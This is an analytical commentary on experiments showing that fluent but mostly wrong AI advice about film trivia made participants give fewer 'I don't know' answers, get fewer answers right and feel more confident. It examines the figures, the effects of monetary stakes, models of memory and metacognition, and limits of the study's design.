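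In Study 3, wrong answers rose from about 40% of all responses in the baseline group to 88% in the group with advice. Excluding responses where people didn't answer, accuracy fell from about 41% to 11%.

### Where the extra errors came from

In Study 3, without stakes, advice raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of "I don't know" answers fell by 30 points and the share of right answers by 17. The split was similar in Study 4, where "I don't know" answers fell by 33 points and right answers by 20. In Study 2, where people without advice seldom said "I don't know", the drop in right answers accounted for slightly more than half of the increase in wrong answers.

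These are net changes. One of the stored replies correctly gave the turtle's color as green, so a few people must have gained a right answer from the advice. The advice therefore probably displaced somewhat more right answers than the drop in accuracy indicates.

In the baseline groups, which had neither advice nor stakes, people answered 83% of the questions in Study 2 and only 68% in Study 3, yet they got the same share of all questions right. The additional answers in Study 2 therefore seem to have been nearly all wrong. Allowing for sampling error, probably no more than about a quarter of them were right. This comparison is only suggestive because the samples were separate, but it implies that people who said "I don't know" without AI usually had no right answer to give.

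If so, the drop in "I don't know" answers and the drop in accuracy were largely separate harms. People who remembered nothing about Monica's car picked up a false belief, or at least passed on a false answer, while people who would have correctly typed "white" or "a cat" on their own did not.

### The origin of the headline figures

The accuracy figures in the headlines, 27% and 9% (27.5% and 9.2% to one decimal place), are averages over the groups without stakes in Studies 2, 3 and 4. The confidence figures, 30 and 76, come from the groups without stakes in Study 2 alone, and the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% comes from Study 1b.

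Only Study 2 measured all three outcomes in the same people. Without stakes, advice cut "I don't know" answers from 17% to 1%, lowered accuracy from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76. This single experiment therefore supports the headline figures for accuracy and confidence. The drop in "I don't know" answers was much smaller than the headline figure, possibly because asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

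The size of the rise in confidence depends on which groups one compares. The researchers write in the paper's summary that confidence nearly doubled, which fits the groups with stakes (73.5 compared with 37.7). In the discussion, they write that it was roughly two and a half times as high, which fits the groups without stakes (75.9 compared with 29.6). Capraro combined the two comparisons in a comment to The Next Web, saying that accuracy was "only one third" but that people were "twice as confident". Without stakes, accuracy fell to a third, but confidence more than doubled.

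The Next Web also reported that money raised accuracy with advice from 9% to 16%, "well below" the 27% that people scored without advice. The 16% is the average across the three groups that had both advice and stakes. The comparable figure is the 29% average for people who had stakes but no advice.

### What pure copying would score

Someone who copied every reply from the model would score 5.6% on average, or 11.1% if the coders gave credit for the partly right answer about the uniform, going by the stored replies and answer key in the paper's supplement. Comparing these scores with people's actual accuracy can help show whether they simply copied the model's replies.

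In Study 4, everyone in the AI condition saw a reply to every question. Those without stakes scored 7.2%, which is inside that range.

People in Studies 2 and 3 did not always ask for advice, so the calculation must include the questions they answered on their own. In Study 2, those without stakes asked for advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions and answered the other 0.56 alone. If they did as well on those as the baseline group did, they would have gained 2.6 percentage points. Copying the advice on the rest would have added 5 to 10 points, for a total of about 8% to 13%. They scored 10.0%. In Study 3, where people asked for advice on an average of 5.27 questions, the same calculation gives about 8% to 13%, and they scored 10.5%. Near-universal copying can explain the low scores in all three experiments, and why scores were lowest in Study 4, where nobody could avoid seeing the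 advice.

The results fit less well with the explanation that people relied more on their own memories. If people in Study 4 had answered a quarter of the questions from memory, as accurately as the baseline group, and copied the rest, they would have scored at least 11%, but they scored 7.2%.

The scores also suggest that people copied the details. If everyone had shortened "a 2007 Fiat 500" to "a car", which the key accepts, copying would have earned at least 22%. Most people must have typed something more specific and lost the point.

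These calculations use only group averages, which can be the same even when people behave differently. A person who ignored the advice and guessed badly would score as low as one who copied it. But the baseline group got 28% right, so independent guessing is unlikely to explain scores as low as 7%. Comparing each person's typed answer with the reply they had seen would be a more direct test.

### Confidence and calibration

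In Study 2, people's confidence was close to their accuracy on average when they had no advice, but far above it when they did. The table compares the two, with a positive difference meaning overconfidence.

| Stakes | Condition | Average confidence (0–100) | Accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Baseline | 29.6 | 27.6 | 2.0 |
| No | AI | 75.9 | 10.0 | 65.9 |
| Yes | Baseline | 37.7 | 33.4 | 4.3 |
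| Yes | AI | 73.5 | 17.3 | 56.2 |

Participants also rated their confidence on questions where they had suspended judgment. Someone who typed "I don't know" and moved the slider to 0 would pull the average down, and the baseline group did this much more often than the group with advice. Part of the 46-point gap in confidence could therefore reflect how often people suspended judgment rather than how sure they were of the answers they gave.

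The largest possible contribution is easy to work out. If s is the share of questions that a group suspended, then

average confidence = (1 − s) × confidence in given answers + s × confidence on suspended questions

People in the baseline group without stakes suspended 17.3% of questions. If they had all rated those questions at 0, their confidence in the answers they gave would have averaged 29.6 ÷ 0.827, or about 36. If they had rated them all at 100, it would have averaged about 15. The group with advice suspended only 1.4% of questions, so its average lies between 75.6 and 77.0 whatever those ratings were.

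Ratings on suspended questions can account for at most about 6 points of the 46-point gap in confidence, so the gap on questions that people answered was at least 40 points. Those ratings may instead have made the gap look smaller than it was. Without the suspended questions, people with advice were still overconfident by at least 65 points.

The bounds are less conclusive for the baseline group. If people rated suspended questions at 0, they were about 36% sure of the answers they gave and got 33% of them right, which is very good calibration. If they gave suspended questions high ratings to show they were certain they didn't know the answer, they were underconfident. Either way, the group was at most slightly overconfident.

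That is a better result than earlier research would suggest. In *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions*, Martín-Luengo, Zinchenko and colleagues (2020) asked 103 native Russian speakers to answer 500 multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer. People were overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. The film questions were difficult, with only 28% answered correctly, so the baseline group should have been noticeably overconfident.

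The question format may be one reason the baseline group was not overconfident. A multiple-choice question can include a wrong option that feels familiar. Martín-Luengo and colleagues give the example of Australia's capital, where people who see Sydney listed may confidently pick it over Canberra. The film questions gave the baseline group no options to recognize, so someone who remembered nothing had little to be confident about. The generous answer key may also have contributed. Someone who vaguely recalled a small blue car might have felt unsure, not knowing that "a car" would earn full credit. A stricter key would have lowered accuracy and made the same confidence ratings look more overconfident.

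People's average confidence can also match their average accuracy even if they can't tell which of their answers are right. For example, a group that rated its confidence at 30 for every answer and got 30% right would match perfectly on average, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone pick out the correct answers. Researchers check for this with a calibration curve, which shows the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. The averages from Study 2 show that people without advice had a realistic idea of how well they were doing overall, and that people with advice did not.

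Having money at stake narrowed the gap in confidence between people with and without advice from 46 points to 36, a statistically significant change (p = .006). Most of the narrowing came from people without advice, whose confidence rose by 8 points. Confidence among people with advice fell by only about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. They still became less overconfident, mostly because they got more answers right.

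### Fewer requests, more right answers

Having money at stake made people ask for less advice. In Study 2, people with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.93 questions, compared with 5.44 for those without. In Study 3, the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53, which was still about three questions out of four.

Money also made people with advice more accurate. Their scores rose from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 10.5% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. All three scores with money at stake are above the 11% that people could get by only copying the model's replies, so at least some of these people were using something other than those replies.

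Asking for advice less often probably explains part of the improvement. In Study 2, people with stakes made on average half a request fewer, which is about 8% of the questions. If they answered those questions as accurately as the baseline group with stakes, that would account for about 2 of the 7 points they gained. The contribution could be larger, because people are most likely to skip the advice when they already know the answer.

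Study 4 shows that people asking for advice less often cannot be the whole explanation, because the advice appeared automatically and accuracy still rose with stakes. The share of wrong answers fell from 92% to 79%. Right answers rose by 7 points, and "I don't know" answers made up the rest of the difference. With stakes, people must have more often read the model's reply and then decided to write something else.

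In Studies 3 and 4, the payments restored about a third of the accuracy that people had lost to the advice, but only about a fifth of the lost "I don't know" responses. If people with money at stake had ignored the advice on a random selection of questions, the two should have recovered by about the same proportion. They seem to have set the advice aside mostly on questions where they had a better answer, from memory or elsewhere.

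For people without advice, money had a less consistent effect. Accuracy rose by almost 6 points in Study 2 (p = .003), fell by 1 point in Study 3 and did not change in Study 4. The average of the three is a gain of less than 2 points, which could be chance. Stakes therefore helped people with advice significantly more than people without it in Studies 3 and 4 (p = .026 and .011), but not in Study 2. (One sentence in the paper's account of Study 4 has this backwards, attributing the improvement to people without advice. The figures and tables show that it occurred only with advice.)

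A likely reason for the difference is that people with advice had more room to improve. Payment couldn't help people remember a film they had never seen, so the baseline group could improve only by thinking harder or looking things up. People with advice could also go back to an answer they already had.

### Did anyone look up the answers?

The experiments took place online, so participants could have used a search engine or another chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who overrode the advice had checked it elsewhere.

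Payments can encourage this sort of checking. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, Grewenig, Werner and colleagues (2019) offered rewards for accuracy in a representative online survey. The rewards made people's estimates of public school spending more accurate but had no effect on their estimates of earnings by professional degree. Clusters of identical answers suggested that the improvement may have come from online searches. A few people searching could also explain why stakes raised both accuracy and confidence in the baseline group of Study 2, but it would then be odd that the more prominent payment reminders in Studies 3 and 4 had no such effect.

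The baseline group's average rose by almost 6 points. It would have risen that much if just one person in ten had responded to the stakes by copying from a chatbot as good as ChatGPT-5.5, which got five of the six questions right.

Outside help could also have raised the baseline scores even when no money was at stake. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reported a series of surveys with 250 respondents. The share of responses written with the help of a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific, the platform that Marcoccia and colleagues used, to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If as many as 10% of the baseline participants without stakes had used a chatbot and got five out of six right, they would account for about 8 percentage points of the group's 27.5% average, and everyone else would have averaged 21%.

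Some of the baseline's right answers would then have come from a better AI and not from memory. The advice would still have had an effect, because 21% is more than twice the 9% that people scored with it. Outside help must have been rarer in the AI condition without stakes. If 10% of those people had used a good chatbot, they would have given almost all of the group's right answers, leaving hardly any for the large majority who had at least a one-in-three chance of reading that the turtle was green.

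### What the wrong answers cost

With 10 cents to gain or lose on each answer, the average result over six questions for people with stakes is

60 cents × (share correct − share wrong)

In Study 3, people without advice got 26.9% right and 32.4% wrong, and lost about 3 cents on average. People with advice got 16.0% right and 76.2% wrong, and lost about 36 cents on average. The average losses without and with advice were 7 and 38 cents in Study 2, and 4 and 39 cents in Study 4. Access to the advice cost people an average of 31 to 35 cents each, nearly as much as their base pay of £0.30.

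Changing "I don't know" to a wrong answer costs 10 cents, while changing a right answer to a wrong one costs 20. In Study 3, the drop in "I don't know" answers accounts for about 20 cents of the 33-cent difference, and the drop in right answers accounts for the other 13.

The baseline groups also lost a little money on average and would have done better to leave every question blank. The rule rewards answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and these people were right on between 42% and 45% of the questions they answered. In Study 2, their ratings suggest that they answered too often. Even if they rated every suspended question at 0, their confidence in the answers they gave would have averaged only 48, so they must have given many answers that they thought were more likely wrong than right.

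People with advice made a different mistake, which was to overestimate how likely their answers were to be right. In the Study 2 group with stakes, their confidence in the answers they gave averaged between 73 and 75, well above the 50% needed to make answering worthwhile. If those ratings had been accurate probabilities, these people would have gained about 28 cents each, but they lost 38 cents. Answering was the right choice by their own estimates, so their losses aren't evidence that they were careless about the money.

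How real these losses felt depends on what people expected to happen if their total was negative. The paper gives the payment rule but doesn't explain how the researchers settled a total below zero. Prolific's guidance for researchers describes bonuses as payments on top of the normal reward, which makes them suitable for paying winnings but not for collecting losses. A participant who assumed that the worst possible total was zero would have had less reason to hold back. For example, someone who had suspended the first five questions could guess at the sixth with a chance of winning 10 cents and nothing to lose. This assumption might help explain why people in the baseline groups with stakes gave so many answers they doubted. It would matter less for people with advice, since most of them seem to have expected to win.

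## Explanations for why an available answer displaces "I don't know"

Someone who types "a falcon" instead of "I don't know" may have become more confident in that answer, or more willing to give an answer they doubt. An older model from memory research separates these two changes, and the confidence ratings in Study 2 can be used to check which one fits.

### Judging an answer and deciding whether to give it

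*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes two steps between finding an answer in memory and giving it. In the monitoring step, a person judges how likely the best answer that comes to mind is to be right. In the control step, they give the answer if that probability meets their threshold and withhold it if it doesn't.

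The best threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose a right answer earns G, a wrong one costs L, and withholding earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, an answer is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so it pays to answer when

p ≥ L ÷ (G + L)

In the film experiments, people could gain or lose 10 cents, so the best threshold is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If a wrong answer cost ten times what a right one earned, the best threshold would be 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. With no money at stake, G and L are both zero and the formula is undefined, so people must set their threshold on other grounds, such as how much they dislike being wrong or how soon they want to finish.

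Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa, using 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then retook the test for money, and this time they could skip questions. The researchers therefore had a confidence rating for every answer, including those the students later withheld.

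Students' confidence averaged 89% for the answers they gave and 29% for those they withheld. A single confidence threshold for each student correctly predicted 92% of their decisions to give or withhold an answer. Among students who wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the estimated threshold averaged 50% when gains and losses were equal and 80% when the penalty was ten times the reward. When gains and losses were equal, letting these students skip questions raised the share of their given answers that were correct from 47% to 76%, but lowered the share of all questions they got right from 47% to 38%.

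In a second experiment, with 30 students, Koriat and Goldsmith included "deceptive" questions, which tend to bring a wrong answer to mind. When asked who composed the "Unfinished Symphony", many people confidently name Mozart or Beethoven instead of Schubert. On these questions, the students' confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still relied on it to decide whether to answer. Their confidence averaged 67% for the answers they gave and 15% for those they withheld. Koriat and Goldsmith assume that people cannot directly perceive whether an answer is correct and so have nothing better to rely on than how sure they feel.

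Wrong advice seems to have made the film questions deceptive. On ordinary questions in the second experiment, the Haifa students' confidence averaged 31% and they got 28% right, almost the same as the 30% and 28% for people in Study 2 who had neither advice nor stakes. On the deceptive questions, the students' confidence averaged 32% and they got 12% right. The gap was far wider with AI advice, where confidence averaged 76% and people got 10% right.

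### A lower threshold or higher confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people's threshold for answering falls when a fluent answer is available. In their interpretation, this reduces "I don't know" answers and inflates confidence, and it lowers accuracy because the advice was usually wrong.

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a lower threshold only lets through weaker answers that a person already had in mind. It doesn't make the person surer of them, and it can't stop the person from giving a right answer they would otherwise have given. The table compares this with what should happen if the advice gave people new answers they believed. The results are for the people in Study 2 who had no stakes.

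| Measure | If only the threshold fell | If people believed the advice | Result without and with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment suspension | Lower | Lower | 17% and 1% |
| Confidence, all questions | Unchanged | Higher | 30 and 76 |
| Confidence in answers given | Lower | Higher | At most 36, and about 76 |
| Accuracy | The same or higher | Lower, if the advice is wrong | 28% and 10% |

When people had both advice and stakes, their average confidence was 73.5, which was high enough to lead them to answer most questions even if their threshold for answering had stayed at the best level of 50. A lower threshold therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and it may not be part of it.

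The baseline groups' confidence ratings support the same conclusion. If people answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold, the average threshold behind a group's answers can't exceed the group's average confidence in those answers. That average was at most 36 without stakes and 48 with them. The typical answer in the AI condition was rated around 75, well above both limits.

Average ratings aren't enough to determine whether the threshold for answering also fell, though. A participant who rated four answers at 100 and two at 30 would average about 77, but with a threshold of 36 they would withhold two of the six. People with advice and no stakes withheld about one answer in 70. If many of their ratings were low, their threshold must have fallen as well.

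Under the model, money may also have had little effect because, by Marcoccia and colleagues' own estimates, people with advice seldom had a reason to withhold an answer. The researchers instead take the small effect as a sign that the tendency to defer to AI is strong enough to persist despite small incentives. With a reward of 10 cents, the penalty would have to be about 28 cents before the best threshold rose above the average confidence of people with advice. A penalty of $1 would raise the threshold to 91, and many more of them should then write "I don't know" if they still compare their confidence with a threshold. At least some probably do, since stakes raised their judgment suspension by six points in Studies 3 and 4.

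### What question-by-question data could settle

A more direct test would compare people with and without advice on questions where they felt equally sure. In its simplest form, it would fit this equation to the individual responses:

log-odds of answering = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × AI

If b₂ is zero, equally confident people are equally willing to answer whether or not they have advice, and the advice works entirely through confidence. If b₂ is positive, people with advice also need less confidence to answer.

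Study 2 collected a rating after every question, but the paper analyzes only each person's average. Marcoccia and colleagues say that all their data are public, so anyone could run this test if the files list each rating next to its answer.

The result would still be uncertain because the two groups with advice in Study 2 gave only about 40 "I don't know" responses between them, compared with about 460 in the baseline groups. It is also unclear what a confidence rating means when someone has withheld their answer. And because people rated their confidence after responding, committing to an answer could have made them feel surer.

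Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure avoids most of these problems. Researchers could show people the advice, require them to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer, and then let them withdraw answers with money at stake. They would need far more than six questions to estimate how confident each person must be to keep an answer.

### Fluency in place of checking

The advice may have mainly raised confidence, and Marcoccia and colleagues use the concept of epistemia to explain why people believed it. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. That study compared how six language models, experts and other people rated news outlets. The models often agreed with the experts, but seemed to rely on associations between words instead of reasoning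 about context.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) develop the idea in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They explain that people are susceptible because fluent, confident speech is often a sign in everyday life that the speaker knows the subject, so people use it to judge credibility. They cite a mock trial in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible, and a later experiment in which people trusted a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one describing the same accident. Participants began to discount unjustified confidence only with experience.

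In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, fluency would distort the monitoring step. If so, people should say "I don't know" more often when the AI replies with the single word "blue", or admits to being unsure, than when it replies with a polished sentence. The film experiments couldn't test this prediction because all the stored replies were fluent and confident.

Epistemia is harder to test as Quattrociocchi and colleagues define it. They call it a structural condition, not a psychological quirk, and say that it persists even when an AI is accurate. But people who had sensibly learned to trust an accurate AI would also stop saying "I don't know", so that behavior would not favor epistemia over other explanations. Marcoccia and colleagues use the word instead for people's tendency to accept plausible output without checking it. An experiment can measure that tendency, but naming it doesn't explain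 why people have it.

They also suggest that people who delegate judgment to an AI may take on its inability to suspend judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise hold that people can withhold judgment while language models must always predict. But a model can produce the words "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to tests that reward guessing, which developers could change. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts the warning that fluency can hide a lack of justification, but argues that the warning rests on the wrong comparison between human and machine judgment.

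### Confidence in oneself or in the AI

People may also mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, which found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. Psychologists usually explain such effects through transactive memory, a system in which people rely on partners to remember things for them and can lose track of which knowledge is their own.

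This account predicts that people will not only rate the answer "blue" highly but also believe that they remember the uniform, and that some of that belief will last after the AI is gone. Study 2 asked only how confident people were in their answer, so a participant who trusted the AI but remembered nothing could honestly have entered 90. The University of Waterloo experiment is a reason for caution, since people with internet access were slightly more likely to say that they didn't know.

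Other researchers have measured people's confidence in the AI separately from their confidence in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. In their second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice from ChatGPT or not. Seeing the advice raised both kinds of confidence.

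Exposure to AI advice can make people more confident in themselves as well as in the tool. Some of the added confidence may have been justified, because people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans. But Colombatto and colleagues had removed a key step from each piece of advice, and people who relied on it often didn't notice it was missing. Planning a party has no single right answer, so the results may not carry over to questions that do, such as the color of a shirt.

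### Over-reliance on automated aids

Researchers were studying automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, long before chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which describes people checking automated aids less closely as they come to trust them more. They also cite experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which holding people accountable for accuracy made them less likely to accept a recommendation when there was evidence against it.

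The effects of money in the film experiments are consistent with automation bias. People with money at stake asked for less advice and overrode it more often, which made them more accurate. But these effects don't establish automation bias as the explanation, since money could also motivate people to look past fluent wording or search their own memories.

Growing trust in the AI would be a more distinctive explanation. The researchers don't describe telling participants after each question whether they had been right, so people had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. Any trust must have come mostly from earlier experience or from the replies themselves. If it came from earlier experience, people who had already found AI tools reliable should have given up "I don't know" most readily. If people trust machines in particular, the effect should also be weaker when the same words come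 from a person, but the film experiments had no human adviser for comparison.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that epistemia is a form of automation bias. They argue that automation bias requires a system that could in principle deserve trust, whereas a language model has no means of forming or revising beliefs. This seems too strict, because an autopilot can be reliable without having beliefs, and people can trust it too much without supposing that it has any.

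### Why people did not discount the advice

People's readiness to accept the AI's answers is surprising because they usually give advice too little weight. Researchers typically measure this by asking for a numerical estimate, showing the person an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If you guess that two cities are 400 kilometers apart, an adviser says 700, and you settle on 500, you have moved 100 of the 300 kilometers toward the advice. You gave the advice a weight of one third. That is about the average weight in Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite. Averaging two independent estimates would usually be more accurate.

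*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People gave advice an average weight of 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Participants in the film experiments, by contrast, seem to have copied most of what they read.

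The contrast is partly due to the task. A person can settle on a distance between 400 and 700 kilometers, but there is no answer between a cat and a falcon. An average weight of one third could mean that everyone moved a third of the way toward the advice, or that a third of people switched completely and the rest ignored it. With most of the film questions, people can only switch completely or ignore the advice.

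The usual causes of discounting advice were also weaker. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people may stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Participants in the film experiments were never asked for a first answer, and someone who remembers nothing about Asenath's pet has no reasons of their own to prefer. Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that people take more advice when they know little or the decision is hard.

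Participants in the film experiments also had few cues for judging the adviser, and confident wording was one of them. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* lists confidence among the things people take into account, along with an adviser's past accuracy and expertise.

Marcoccia and colleagues still find something unusual in their results, for two reasons. First, some people gave up right answers that they knew or could have worked out. Second, advice that contradicts a person's own view normally lowers their confidence, which should make them more likely to withhold an answer, but the film participants became more confident and withheld fewer answers. The researchers suggest that people stopped deliberating when they saw the fluent reply, before they had weighed it against their own view.

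The lost right answers need explaining, but the second reason assumes that people already had a view that the advice contradicted. In Study 4, the advice appeared with the question, and in the earlier experiments people could ask for it before trying to remember the film. Someone who reads "falcon" before picturing the scene may never recall the cat, and so may feel no conflict.

An experiment could test this by having people write down their own answer before they see the advice. If advice mostly keeps people from searching their memory, they should keep many more of their right answers when they answer first. If they instead replaced a remembered "cat" with the AI's "falcon" and became more confident, fluent advice would be overriding what they know, as Marcoccia and colleagues suspect.

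## What the experiments can and cannot show

Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who could get answers from an AI with people who got no help. Random assignment makes that comparison sound, but the AI was almost always wrong, the questions were unusual, and no group got answers from another source. No published critique of the study had surfaced by early December 2026. The researchers discuss some of its weaknesses, and others follow from the design.

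### An AI chosen to fail

People mostly copied the AI, so the fall in accuracy depends heavily on which model the researchers picked. The result cannot show whether AI makes people less accurate in general.

It is easy to work out how good the AI would have had to be to help. Suppose people copy it on a share c of the questions and do as well on the rest as they would have without it. If the AI is right on a share q of the questions and people alone are right on a share u, then

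change in accuracy = c × (q − u)

Copying an AI's answers raises people's accuracy if the AI is right more often than they are, and lowers it if the AI is right less often. More copying makes either effect larger. Without stakes, people alone were right 27.5% of the time, so any AI more accurate than that would have raised their accuracy. ChatGPT-5.5 got five of the six questions right. If it had given the advice in Study 2, and people had asked for advice just as often and copied every answer, they would have scored about 78% instead of 10%.

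The table shows how often the AI must be right for someone who copies every answer to do better than someone without AI. This threshold is higher when mistakes cost money, because people without AI can avoid losses by saying "I don't know".

| What counts | Compared with | The AI must be right more than |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | People without advice or stakes | 27.5% of the time |
| Earnings, 10 cents either way | People without advice, with stakes | 44% to 47% |
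| Earnings, 10 cents either way | Leaving every question blank | 50% |
| Earnings, if an error costs ten times what a right answer earns | Leaving every question blank | 91% |

An AI that was right 35% of the time would have made these people more accurate but left them with less money. Whether access to an AI is worthwhile depends on both the AI's accuracy and the cost of a mistake.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and secretly varied whether the AI's advice was right. People working alone got about 46% right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Those with access to the AI got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. If people would react to each kind of advice in the same way whatever the mix, access would start to improve their accuracy once the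 AI was right about 38% of the time. If they copied the AI at random, that threshold would be 46%. It is probably lower because they consulted the AI more when they were stuck and rejected slightly more of its wrong advice than of its right advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they wanted to know what people do when an answer is available but unreliable, not to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. This is a good reply about judgment suspension but a weaker one about accuracy, because the figure "a third as often" would have been different with almost any other model.

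The harm from wrong advice is still worth measuring separately. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system should help people when it is right without hurting them when it is wrong. The film experiments tested only the effect of wrong advice, and people who received it did much worse than people who received no advice.

The experiments can't measure whether people tell good advice from bad. When nearly all the advice is wrong, someone who distrusts every AI looks just as discerning as someone who weighs each reply. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act on the difference.

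The turtle question is a small exception. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the turtle was gray, yellow with black patterns, or green, and only green was right. In Study 4, roughly 146 people saw each reply. If they accepted "green" more readily than "gray", they were using at least some judgment. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but its data are public.

### Whether trusting the AI was reasonable

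Participants had already used other AI tools, and much of that experience was probably good. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi tested the AI Overviews in Google's search results on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that about 91% of the overviews contained the right answer in early 2026. The figure had been 85% a few months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

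In Study 2, the confidence of people who had advice and no stakes averaged 76. That would be too low for an AI that is right 91% of the time, and a little low for ChatGPT-5.5, which got 83% of these six questions right. So participants were badly wrong about Step 3.5 Flash, which they apparently got no warning about, but they may have had a fair idea of how good AI tools usually are.

People do have some reasons for caution. Google warns under its AI responses that they may include mistakes. Someone who followed the links would find another reason, because Webb reports that only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by their cited sources. But a person who only notices whether the answers are right would learn to trust the tool.

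The paper's argument that copying the AI's advice was not sensible delegation depends on how unreliable the AI was, which participants could not know in advance. The effect of money is better evidence. If people had copied the advice only because they thought it was the best answer available, 10 cents should have made little difference. Instead, those with money at stake relied on the advice less and got more answers right, so some of the copying in the other groups must have been a way to save effort.

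Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from this that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it. But saving effort is not foolish when a wrong answer carries no penalty and the whole survey pays £0.30. The behavior becomes a problem if people carry it into decisions that matter, and a survey about films can't show whether they do.

A warning might have helped less than expected. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people worked on logic problems from the law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least sure of, and advice that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad.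 Some became more confident after a poor decision about whether to rely on the AI.

In the film experiments, such a warning would probably have seemed to work, because any general drop in trust improves results when almost all the advice is wrong. To find out whether a warning helps people judge advice better or only makes them more suspicious, researchers would have to include a good share of correct replies.

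### No other source gave the same answers

In the five experiments, the baseline group got no advice, and no group got the same wrong answers from a person, a website or a search engine. People with advice had a possible answer in front of them, it came in confident prose, and they knew an AI had written it. Any of these differences could have made them stop saying "I don't know".

The paper's title is still accurate, since AI advice did suppress "I don't know" answers compared with no advice. But the design can't support the stronger reading that AI does this and other sources would not. A student who hears a classmate say "I think it was a falcon" might write down "falcon" just as readily.

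Researchers could distinguish between the possibilities by reusing the 18 stored replies. They would tell some participants that an AI wrote the replies, and others that the replies came from a film fan or a website. If judgment suspension fell equally in all these groups, the label would not matter. Existing experiments that compare AI with human advisers used other tasks.

Marcoccia and colleagues had no comparison group, so they rely on the contrast with earlier research, in which people gave advisers too little weight. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca, one reason people resist advice is that they accept that the adviser generally knows more than they do but decide that this case is an exception. That is harder to do when the question is about a film they have never seen, such as *Joseph: King of Dreams*.

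The paper also suggests why an AI might be worse than a search engine. A search can turn up sources that disagree, which gives people a reason to pause, while a chatbot returns a single decisive answer. This is plausible, but the experiments had no group with ordinary search results to test it.

Perhaps the best defense of the study is that people see AI answers so often that the finding could matter even if any confident answer, including a human's, has the same effect. Few people have a friend who will answer every question within seconds, but AI assistants will, and search engines now show AI answers to people who didn't ask for them.

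### An AI that always had an answer

The AI in these experiments almost never declined to answer, a habit that Marcoccia and colleagues think users may pick up from language models. But models differ widely in how often they decline. On *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of 1,000 factual questions run by the research group Epoch AI, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Instructions also affect the rate. When Epoch AI told models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

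A third condition in which the AI answered "I don't know" to half the film questions would have been very informative. If people pick up a model's habits, they should say "I don't know" more often when it does, perhaps even on questions it answers. The failed requests in Study 1a came close to this by accident, but participants saw an error or a blank screen rather than an "I don't know" from the AI.

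Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or withheld advice on some. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups. When the AI withheld some advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice it did give, while people who did not consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less.

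Most participants in the film experiments were presumably in the second position. The finance results suggest that an AI that sometimes declined to answer might have made them warier of the answers it did give. But Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often people accepted advice, not how often they withheld their own answers.

### What counted as a right answer

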